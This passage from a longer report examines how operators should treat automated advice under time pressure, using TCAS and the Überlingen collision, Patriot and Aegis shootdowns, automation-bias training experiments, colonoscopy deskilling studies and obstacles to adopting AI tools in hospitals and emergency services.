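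To catch cases that nobody has anticipated, software can measure how much a new case differs from its training data and warn operators when the difference is large. But if such cases are rare, most of the warnings are likely to be false, as with the sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts, and operators may soon ignore them.

Even a much better detector can respond only to the data it receives. Hanover's entries in the table showed a suitable runway, acceptable weather and good connections to Hamburg, none of which was unusual. The table had no data on how full the airport was, so no confidence score calculated from it could have fallen because of the traffic.

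## Rules fixed in advance for advice that cannot be checked

Sometimes the operator has too little time to check the advice, however it is displayed. The operator then has to follow or ignore it without knowing whether it is right. An organisation can make that choice in advance, when it has time to test the tool.

A rule fixed in advance can take three forms. It can impose a duty, so that staff must act on a certain kind of advice unless a stated exception applies. It can set a default, which takes effect after a fixed time unless the operator chooses something else. Or it can let the machine act at once and give the operator a way to stop it, as in the automatic mode of the Patriot missile system. If the operator does nothing, the machine's choice goes ahead under the second and third forms, but not under a duty.

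In the Copenhagen call centre trial, no extra ambulance went out if the dispatcher ignored an alert. The centre could instead send one ten seconds after each alert unless the dispatcher cancelled it. The researchers estimated that following every alert would send out 28 extra ambulances for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. If dispatchers cancelled half of the needless ones and none of the others, that number would fall to 14.

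### What TCAS computes and how long it gives

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose advice pilots have a duty to follow. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes in a booklet how it works. The system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and tracks their distance, altitude and direction. It then estimates

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed.

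Two aircraft eight nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 32 seconds before they meet. A similar test applies to altitude, and the system issues an alert only if both tests are satisfied.

The crew first gets a traffic alert 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a *resolution advisory* such as "climb, climb" follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Both come earlier at higher altitudes. The software chooses the direction by modeling a climb and a descent and comparing the vertical separation each would give. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

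The calculation assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* to a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. With 35 seconds' warning, an aircraft in level flight would climb about 710 feet. If the pilot first spent 15 seconds checking the advice, it would climb only about 335 feet, compared with the TCAS target of 600 feet of separation at cruising altitude. With 15 seconds' warning, the same check would leave no time to climb.

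A pilot also has little to check the advice against. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A controller may have a wider view of the traffic, but a resolution advisory appears only when the controller's separation has failed or is about to. The controller also may not know what TCAS has advised the other crew to do, so a pilot who obeys the controller could steer towards an aircraft that is following its own advisory.

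The FAA therefore directs pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The exceptions are when doing so would endanger the flight and when the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The second exception relies on the crew's judgement, which the rule was meant to replace, and some crews have misidentified the other aircraft or lost sight of it.

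The duty rests on a good deal of testing. Developers ran millions of simulated encounters, and the safety studies that the FAA cites estimate that TCAS cuts near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it. That figure includes some that TCAS itself would cause. *TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation by Blajev and Drozdowski for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, estimates more modestly that TCAS cuts the risk of an actual mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

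### Two authorities over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, after flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a delayed Airbus on another frequency and screen. Technicians had put his radar system into a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

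| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller begins ordering a descent | – |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; crew is starting to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot soon complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | – | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not take it in |
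| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew continues down | – |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

According to the BFU, the controller's order came too late to keep the required separation, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

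The Tupolev crew had no clear rule on whether to obey TCAS or the controller. Their flight manual described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgment", and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. Given these documents, the crew's decision looks much less like a lapse in discipline.

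In October 2002, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever a controller said. In 2004, it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. The FAA's instructions now include the same prohibition. The airline association IATA, in guidance based on ICAO's provisions, tells crews to notify the controller immediately if an advisory takes them off their clearance, and to return to their assigned level once the conflict is over. In the United States, the controller is not responsible for separating an aircraft once it has begun manoeuvring in response to an advisory.

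Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advice only once they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two descended at almost the same altitude. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the revised system now mandatory in European airspace, describes this flaw and another. Pilots had often responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, when they should have reduced their vertical speed. The new version replaces that instruction with "level off, level off".

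### How often pilots comply

Pilots have not complied reliably even when their duty was clear. Fortune (2015) reported on a Eurocontrol study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, and the figure rose to 36% for follow-up warnings. None of these incidents led to an accident.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace (*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*). Their article on the same work, *What's going on up there?*, classified only 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as flown in the opposite direction or not followed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

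These figures probably understate how well pilots comply. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute from level flight, and so narrowly fails a test at eight seconds. A pilot who was already climbing at that rate when told to descend would only just have stopped climbing by then. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but pilots still failed to follow almost a third of the advisories correctly. Radar also cannot show whether the crew had the other aircraft in sight. The FAA attributes most cases of no response to visual contact or to approaches to parallel runways.

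Slow reactions do not explain all the noncompliance. Michalski and Drozdowski used a second method that allowed for reaction time, the aircraft's initial climb or descent, and limits on acceleration. FlightGlobal reported from the study that, even with a generous margin, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%, and opposite reactions reached 22%. The study did not investigate why. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

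The rarity of advisories may be part of the explanation. The data contained 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,200 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

### Letting the aircraft respond

Airbus fitted its A380 and A350 with equipment that can fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre without pilot action, partly out of concern that pilots might respond slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs. An automatic response raised that share, but greatly reduced the time in compliance during climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

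Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS largely by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, with a collision rated far worse than a needless alert. Before any flight, a computer calculates the best advice for each situation and stores it in a table, where the onboard system looks it up. The pilot still gets a short vertical command. Because the table does not change in flight, testers can run it through simulated encounters as they did with TCAS.

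The US Air Force went further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any point. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interrupting deliberate low flying. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credited it in 2019 with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts are higher.

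A duty to follow advice would not have helped the unconscious student, who could not have acted on it. The number of saves does not measure the system's error rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. The system also cannot prevent some terrain collisions, for example when the aircraft is too slow to recover.

### When such a rule is defensible

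Three conditions make these aviation rules defensible. First, the task is narrow, since TCAS offers a few vertical manoeuvres and the F-16 system makes one kind of recovery. Second, testers have measured how often the system fails across the situations in which it will be used. Third, everyone involved knows whose instruction prevails. The Überlingen collision shows that the first two conditions are not enough without the third.

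The second condition requires many test cases. If a tool makes no errors in 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free tests. Engineers can simulate that many encounters between two aircraft, whose movements follow known physics, but nobody can yet simulate three million trauma patients as accurately.

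| Tool | Narrow task | Tested error rate | One clear authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Yes | Yes, by simulation and years of monitoring | Yes, since the rules changed |
| Epic's second sepsis model | Yes, a risk score for one condition | Yes, but most flagged patients do not have sepsis | Depends on the hospital |
| AI that drafts battle plans | No, each plan combines many choices | Only in short trials | The commander, who still has to judge the plan |

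A learned risk score can therefore meet the first two conditions and still not justify requiring treatment, because testing has shown that it is wrong too often. It may justify requiring a simple, low-risk response. For example, a hospital with enough staff could require a nurse to examine every flagged patient within 15 minutes, but let a physician decide whether to give antibiotics.

Aviation regulators have begun to set out what developers would have to show about a machine-learning system. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its machine-learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that performance carries over to new data. In November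 2025, it opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which change in use. A test result for a learned system stays valid as long as the operating conditions stay the same, whereas a learning system needs continual reassessment.

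Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement testing. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues examined small neural networks that approximate the tables in a version of ACAS X for drones. They proved that the networks had several required properties and found a case in which one network violated another required property. Each network had only five inputs and 300 internal units. Language models have billions of adjustable values and accept any text, so this method does not extend to them.

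A general-purpose language model advising a trauma team or a battle staff currently meets none of the three conditions. Its task has no clear boundary, so its performance on one set of questions is a poor guide to its performance on the next, and a supplier's update can make earlier test results obsolete. A language model that does one fixed job would come closer to meeting the conditions. For example, a dispatch centre could take a model that only detects whether a caller has said the patient is not breathing, freeze it, test it on thousands of recorded calls, and send an ambulance by default whenever the model detects those reports.

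### Approval by silence

Critics object that a default turns human approval into a formality. If a plan takes effect after ten seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, the operator's silence does not show agreement. The organisation can still say the operator "approved" the action, and the operator may take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to make. Operators who almost never need to intervene may also stop watching. The law may require more meaningful oversight.

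The objection is right about what silence means, but requiring a click does not solve the problem. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has also given a formal approval, and the click hides how little he or she checked. A default at least shows that the real decision was made earlier, by whoever tested the tool and chose the rule. Those people can answer for it if they record every case, look for failures, and can switch the default off. Monitoring TCAS in this way exposed the faults that the later version corrected.

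A hasty veto can also make things worse, because an operator with no time to check must rely on a hunch. With a very reliable tool, even a few wrong vetoes can cancel the benefit of catching its errors. The veto is more useful when it covers specific facts that the tool lacks and the operator can recognize at once, such as a blocked road reported by an ambulance crew.

This defence applies only to tested defaults, and the choice of default still depends on which mistake would be worse. For an air-defence crew facing an unidentified aircraft, an untested "hostile" label does not justify firing when time runs out. If the crew has not responded by then, the default should be to hold fire, even though this leaves people on the ground exposed if the label is correct.

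## Training operators to judge the tool

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base over Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed the aircraft coming straight at the battery, and the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

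Several problems existed before that minute began. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on many missile types from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should answer a radio challenge automatically, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit.

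The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The British inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the crew followed their rules of engagement.

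*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a second shootdown in the same campaign, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the first available one fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead.

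The two cases call for different training. The crew in the Tornado case needed practice in doubting a classification. The officer at headquarters needed to know, under stress, what the system would do when a launcher became ready.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services use these similar weapons.

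Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said crew training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises having aircraft identify the contact visually. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew with one minute to decide about a Tornado that was not replying might therefore have fired too.

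More human control did not prevent a disaster in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew disregarded this and reported a descending military one. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake when they accepted wrong information from their system.

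The two services gave similar machines different roles, so the technology alone does not determine how much authority the operator has. The comparison cannot show that the Navy's training is safer, because the services also differ in their missions, staffing and communications, and Kahn and colleagues give no error rates. Even if Aegis crews had faced as many friendly flights as Patriot crews did in 2003, with the same risk of a shootdown, they would have had about a 14% chance of shooting none down. The manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had learned to treat the system.

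### Telling operators how often the tool is wrong

The simplest training is to give operators the tool's error rate, but one tool can have several. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With two friendly aircraft shot down, Patriot's record can be expressed as

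- one wrong shootdown for every 20,000 or so friendly flights, or
- two wrong engagements out of 11, which is 18%.

The first figure makes the system sound almost perfect. The second is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears, but it excludes any false tracks that crews recognised in time and is based on only 11 engagements, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

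The second figure depends on the threat. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been wrong. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software. The Army had prepared its crews for such attacks but sent them to a war where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Crews therefore need to learn what makes a warning more or less believable, as well as an error rate.

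### Meeting failures in practice

Operators who know that a tool can fail may still not check it. In an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything. Insufficient checking was associated with accepting wrong diagnoses.

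*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey published the same year, reports a companion experiment on a different kind of failure. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one. The students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which could develop a leak or a blocked valve. A diagnostic aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair, and the students could check it by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

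The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers told this group afterwards how many faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third.

| Failure in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
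|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% accepted it | About 74% accepted it |

The percentages for the first missed alarm imply 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second missed alarm, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. On a hospital ward, a patient could die if staff had to learn this from a missed alarm.

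The training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. The reverse happened in the earlier work, where people who had encountered false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the plant any more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so a training programme has to include each kind of failure that matters.

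About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. An instructor who only counts checks would credit these students with good practice. To find out whether they understood the readings, the instructor would have to ask them what the readings meant.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. Failures had stronger effects than good experiences. This is encouraging for trainers, because a few planted faults may have more effect than a long run of correct advice. The study does not show how many months the effect lasts, and neither does the one by Bahner and colleagues, who tested their students on the same day as the training.

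*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, is much more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students overlooked faults even after practice. Flawed advice also misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their course on AI, and brief training did not protect the nurses in the Ohio State experiment. Training can reduce over-reliance, but it should not be an organisation's only safeguard.

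### Practising with explanations

A trainee could study a tool's explanations during practice, when there is time to read them. Suppose a tool flags possible internal bleeding and shows that it relied mainly on a fast pulse and low blood pressure. After 30 practice cases, a trainee may have learned to look at those two readings first. She may also realise that the tool will be less reliable for a patient whose medication slows the pulse.

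*Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments* (Alami, 2024), a University of Virginia dissertation, examined this kind of training as part of an observational case study and two controlled experiments. Training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations. Explanations given as people worked could be as effective as traditional guided training at improving performance and calibrating trust. If that result holds up, organisations could train staff with fewer instructors. But finding no difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good.

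Alami also found that a high workload, or giving the task a low priority, significantly impaired both performance and proper use of the AI. A trainee who uses explanations well in a quiet room may not do so with three casualties waiting. When trainees learn cues from the tool's explanations, they also learn its errors if it gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer and nobody corrects it. An instructor or a known outcome therefore has to show which answers were right.

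### Drills against the clock

Hawley recommends "tough cases" that stretch operators and deepen their understanding of the system. For a Patriot crew, a drill based on the Tornado incident might show a track descending towards the battery with no reply to the radio challenge, and give the crew 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. The track should be a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment in some runs and a real missile in others. If it were always friendly, crews would learn to hold fire whenever they saw that pattern.

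Time limits matter in training because they restrict which checks are possible. Someone who practises with ten minutes per case may learn six checks but not know which to make when there is time for only one. A timed drill can teach that choice. It can also teach a crew how long they can safely wait before acting, which might have saved the Tornado.

Drills need far more failures than real work provides, and this can make trainees trust the tool too little. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time in service, but wrong in five of the 20 cases in a drill. A trainee using the earlier estimate (correct answers plus one, divided by the total plus two) would put its accuracy at 73%. With the earlier figures for harm from errors and delay, she would think a check was worth about 65 seconds when it is worth less than five. Instructors should tell trainees that the drill contains more failures than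 real work does, and give them the real rate afterwards. They should also score how much correct advice the trainee rejected, because otherwise someone who rejects everything will get full marks for catching errors.

The Army changed its training after 2003. Trainees now work through incidents like the shootdowns and learn to query the system to confirm or challenge a classification. But Hawley reports that similar incidents occurred in later tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The crews may have learned the particular cases without learning to handle new ones, which would fit the narrow learning that Bahner and colleagues found. Instructors can make this less likely by changing the faults each time and having someone outside the unit choose them.

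Hawley also says that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training and moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In fiscal year 2015, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still listed better preparation of Patriot operators for combat among its unfulfilled recommendations. Hawley's account is largely personal, and he had warned the Army about automation in 1992, so he has some stake in the explanation. But he also doubts his own remedy, because he thinks simulators are least able to reproduce the extreme situations in which a skilled operator matters most. He says that expecting people to reliably supervise a complex automated system is "in many respects" unreasonable.

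### Why a little knowledge can be worse than none

An organisation with little time for training may settle for a short introduction to AI. A survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gives some reason to worry about this. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate how much they know.

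One explanation is that people learn what a tool can do before they learn where it fails. A newcomer who has never seen the tool work has no reason to trust it. After the newcomer sees it get ten routine cases right, the same simple estimate puts its accuracy at 92%, and the newcomer has no reason to expect less on a rare case that the tool handles badly. Only someone who has also seen the rare cases will know when to be careful. Kahn and colleagues describe something similar in drivers, who can come to misunderstand a car's automated features after using them only a few times.

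The survey did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so another difference between them, such as education or an interest in technology, might explain the pattern. Its participants were also members of the public, who were not responsible for real decisions to shoot something down. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing one tool well. A physician who can explain how a neural network learns may not know that the hospital's sepsis model does poorly on patients who have just had surgery.

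The result gives little reason to keep people ignorant, but more reason to avoid the usual vendor demonstration. If training lasts only an hour, the instructor should spend much of it on cases the tool gets wrong.

### Losing the skill to work without it

Operators can judge a tool only if they can still do some of the work themselves. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report that the crash raised concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills. A confusing flurry of warnings also played a part, so this accident alone cannot show how much any loss of skill contributed.

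There is better data from colonoscopy, though it is not emergency work. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they go. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

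The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

If exposure to AI caused this decline, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 would leave with no adenoma found. But Budzyń and colleagues analysed existing records and did not randomise patients, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

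A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures at three clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

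| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds after removal, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The last column, which allows for differences between individuals, shows no clear gain or loss for the less experienced group. The group seems to have kept some of its improvement, but this is misleading because three of its seven members did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, and members with higher detection rates to begin with did most of the other procedures.

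The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but a drop in the experienced group's detection rate from 28% to 23% is still within the plausible range. One study also counted polyps while the other counted adenomas, which are only one type of polyp. And the AI had not noticeably changed what the experienced Norwegians found while it was on. If they hardly relied on it, turning it off would have had little effect.

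Learning with AI from the start could have different effects. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares the later, independent work of endoscopists who trained with and without AI, and reports better quality measures for those who trained with it. The study included only six endoscopists, so a difference in talent between two or three of them could have produced the result.

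It is too early to say that AI support generally wears away skill, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify regular practice without the tool, particularly because people need the skill most when the tool has failed.

### Keeping unaided practice in the schedule

If the tool helps, working without it on real cases makes results worse. With AI, the share of procedures in which the less experienced Norwegians found polyps rose by 7.6 percentage points. If they had switched it off for one procedure in ten, they would have missed a polyp of that size in roughly one extra patient for every 130 procedures. The experienced group would apparently have missed no more polyps with it switched off.

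Emergency operators can practise without the tool on recorded cases instead of live ones. Dispatchers can listen to old calls with the alerts hidden and say when they would have sent an ambulance, and air-defence crews can classify recorded tracks by hand. Operators can also give their own answer before seeing the tool's advice, which exercises the skill on live cases but takes extra time. Crews should also practise losing the tool halfway through a case, because a drill that starts with the tool off doesn't test how well they notice a problem and take over. Hawley notes that people who have been monitoring automation are slower to do both.

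Neither colonoscopy study shows how much practice is enough. A service could start with monthly sessions, then lengthen the interval for some staff and see whether their unaided scores fall. It would have to pool results across staff, because one person's record is too noisy. Reliably detecting a drop like Poland's, from 28.4% to 22.4%, takes about 800 unaided procedures before and 800 after. Testing staff on recorded cases takes fewer, because everyone can review the same cases and the instructor already knows the answers.

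Busy managers tend to cancel practice that has no fixed place on the rota. The most dependable way to protect it is to make passing a test without the tool a condition of qualifying for the job, as services already do with other skills, and to stop anyone who fails from supervising the tool alone until they have retrained.

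## Organisational obstacles, responsibility and law

A tool can pass its tests and still go unused. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a large public hospital in Brisbane, which introduced AI software that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. The study draws on 43 interviews with radiologists and with radiographers, who take the images. The interviews took place before the eight-week rollout, during it and in the following year.

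The software had regulatory approval, and four radiologists who tried it in 2021 had reported good experiences. After the rollout, some radiologists used it as a second check once they had read the scan themselves, and others ignored it. One consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong" (a registrar is a doctor in specialist training).

Nobody in this study had to decide in seconds, so it cannot show how a trauma team or an air-defence crew would react. But extra steps and slow connections are likely to matter more when people have less time to decide.

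### Why tools that pass a test go unused

Naicker and colleagues counted the barriers and enablers that staff described. The table leaves out a few smaller categories of barrier.

| | Before rollout | During rollout | After rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| All barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Organisational barriers | 26 | 14 | 18 |
| Technical barriers | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| Barriers among users, such as distrust | 7 | 4 | 13 |
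| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |

Staff described 3.5 barriers per interview before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 afterwards, so the rollout itself was probably the worst period. The total number of barriers rose after the rollout, but the researchers also held twice as many interviews then. The counts do not measure how serious each barrier was.

Some of the technical barriers concerned data and connections. In Brisbane, the AI's output did not always appear, and the order of the images varied from one scanner to another. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at a Norwegian health trust with software that looks for fractures on X-rays. Each image had to be taken from the hospital's archive, stripped of patient details, sent to a cloud service in Belgium and returned, which took between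 one and five minutes. That is tolerable for a broken wrist, but with the same delay, a crew with 90 seconds to respond to a missile would often get the answer too late.

Armed forces also need permission to connect equipment to their networks and to use radio frequencies. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on equipment for stopping drones. It identifies these permissions, along with safety and legal reviews, as reasons tested equipment reached operators slowly. The memorandum covers counter-drone equipment in general, not only AI, but an AI tool that needs live sensor data could be delayed for the same reasons.

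A tool may also fit badly with the way people already work. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from the Vienna Fire Department, reports that tactical commanders make limited use of the digital decision support that fire services have. It says that many tools follow official command doctrine, in which commanders list and evaluate options, but that experienced commanders seldom do this. Giving them more information for comparing options therefore adds to what they have to sort through while the fire grows.

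Kern and colleagues give the example of a 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, where ammonium nitrate exploded and killed several firefighters. The crews had begun a conventional attack on the fire. The researchers give conflicting accounts of how much the crews knew about the chemical, but say the crews did not realise how quickly it could explode. A complete list of the chemicals on site might not have helped them. A message such as "may detonate, withdraw" would have been much easier to use.

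The argument fits what Klein found among fire commanders, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kern and colleagues take the claim of limited use from earlier publications. Their project combines interviews, observation of exercises and virtual-reality simulations, but the paper reports no measurements from these. In defence, *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) similarly questions "rationalistic" approaches to adopting AI and favours studying experts in the workplace where they use it.

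Extra work can also put people off an accurate tool. Brisbane radiologists had to scroll through additional images after reading the normal scan. One consultant held back finished reports for a few hours in case the AI's output arrived later. A tool that saved two minutes in one case out of ten, but took 20 seconds to look at in every case, would save an average of only 12 seconds per case, so its users would lose an average of eight. A test that measured only accuracy would not detect this loss.

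*Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University about energy control rooms, reports that staff may form an opinion of a tool before they have used it. It also concludes that failed integration is mainly a governance problem. Both ideas still need testing, because the thesis rests on interviews with only three people, two who work in the energy sector and one who researches AI security.

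The Brisbane study gives somewhat stronger evidence about early impressions. Naicker and colleagues report that early false alarms and poor communication continued to limit use of the software even after some technical faults had been fixed. It is hard to know how much of this was due to a lasting bad impression, because half of the barriers staff described after the rollout were still technical. Some of the distrust may have been an accurate judgement of the software at the time.

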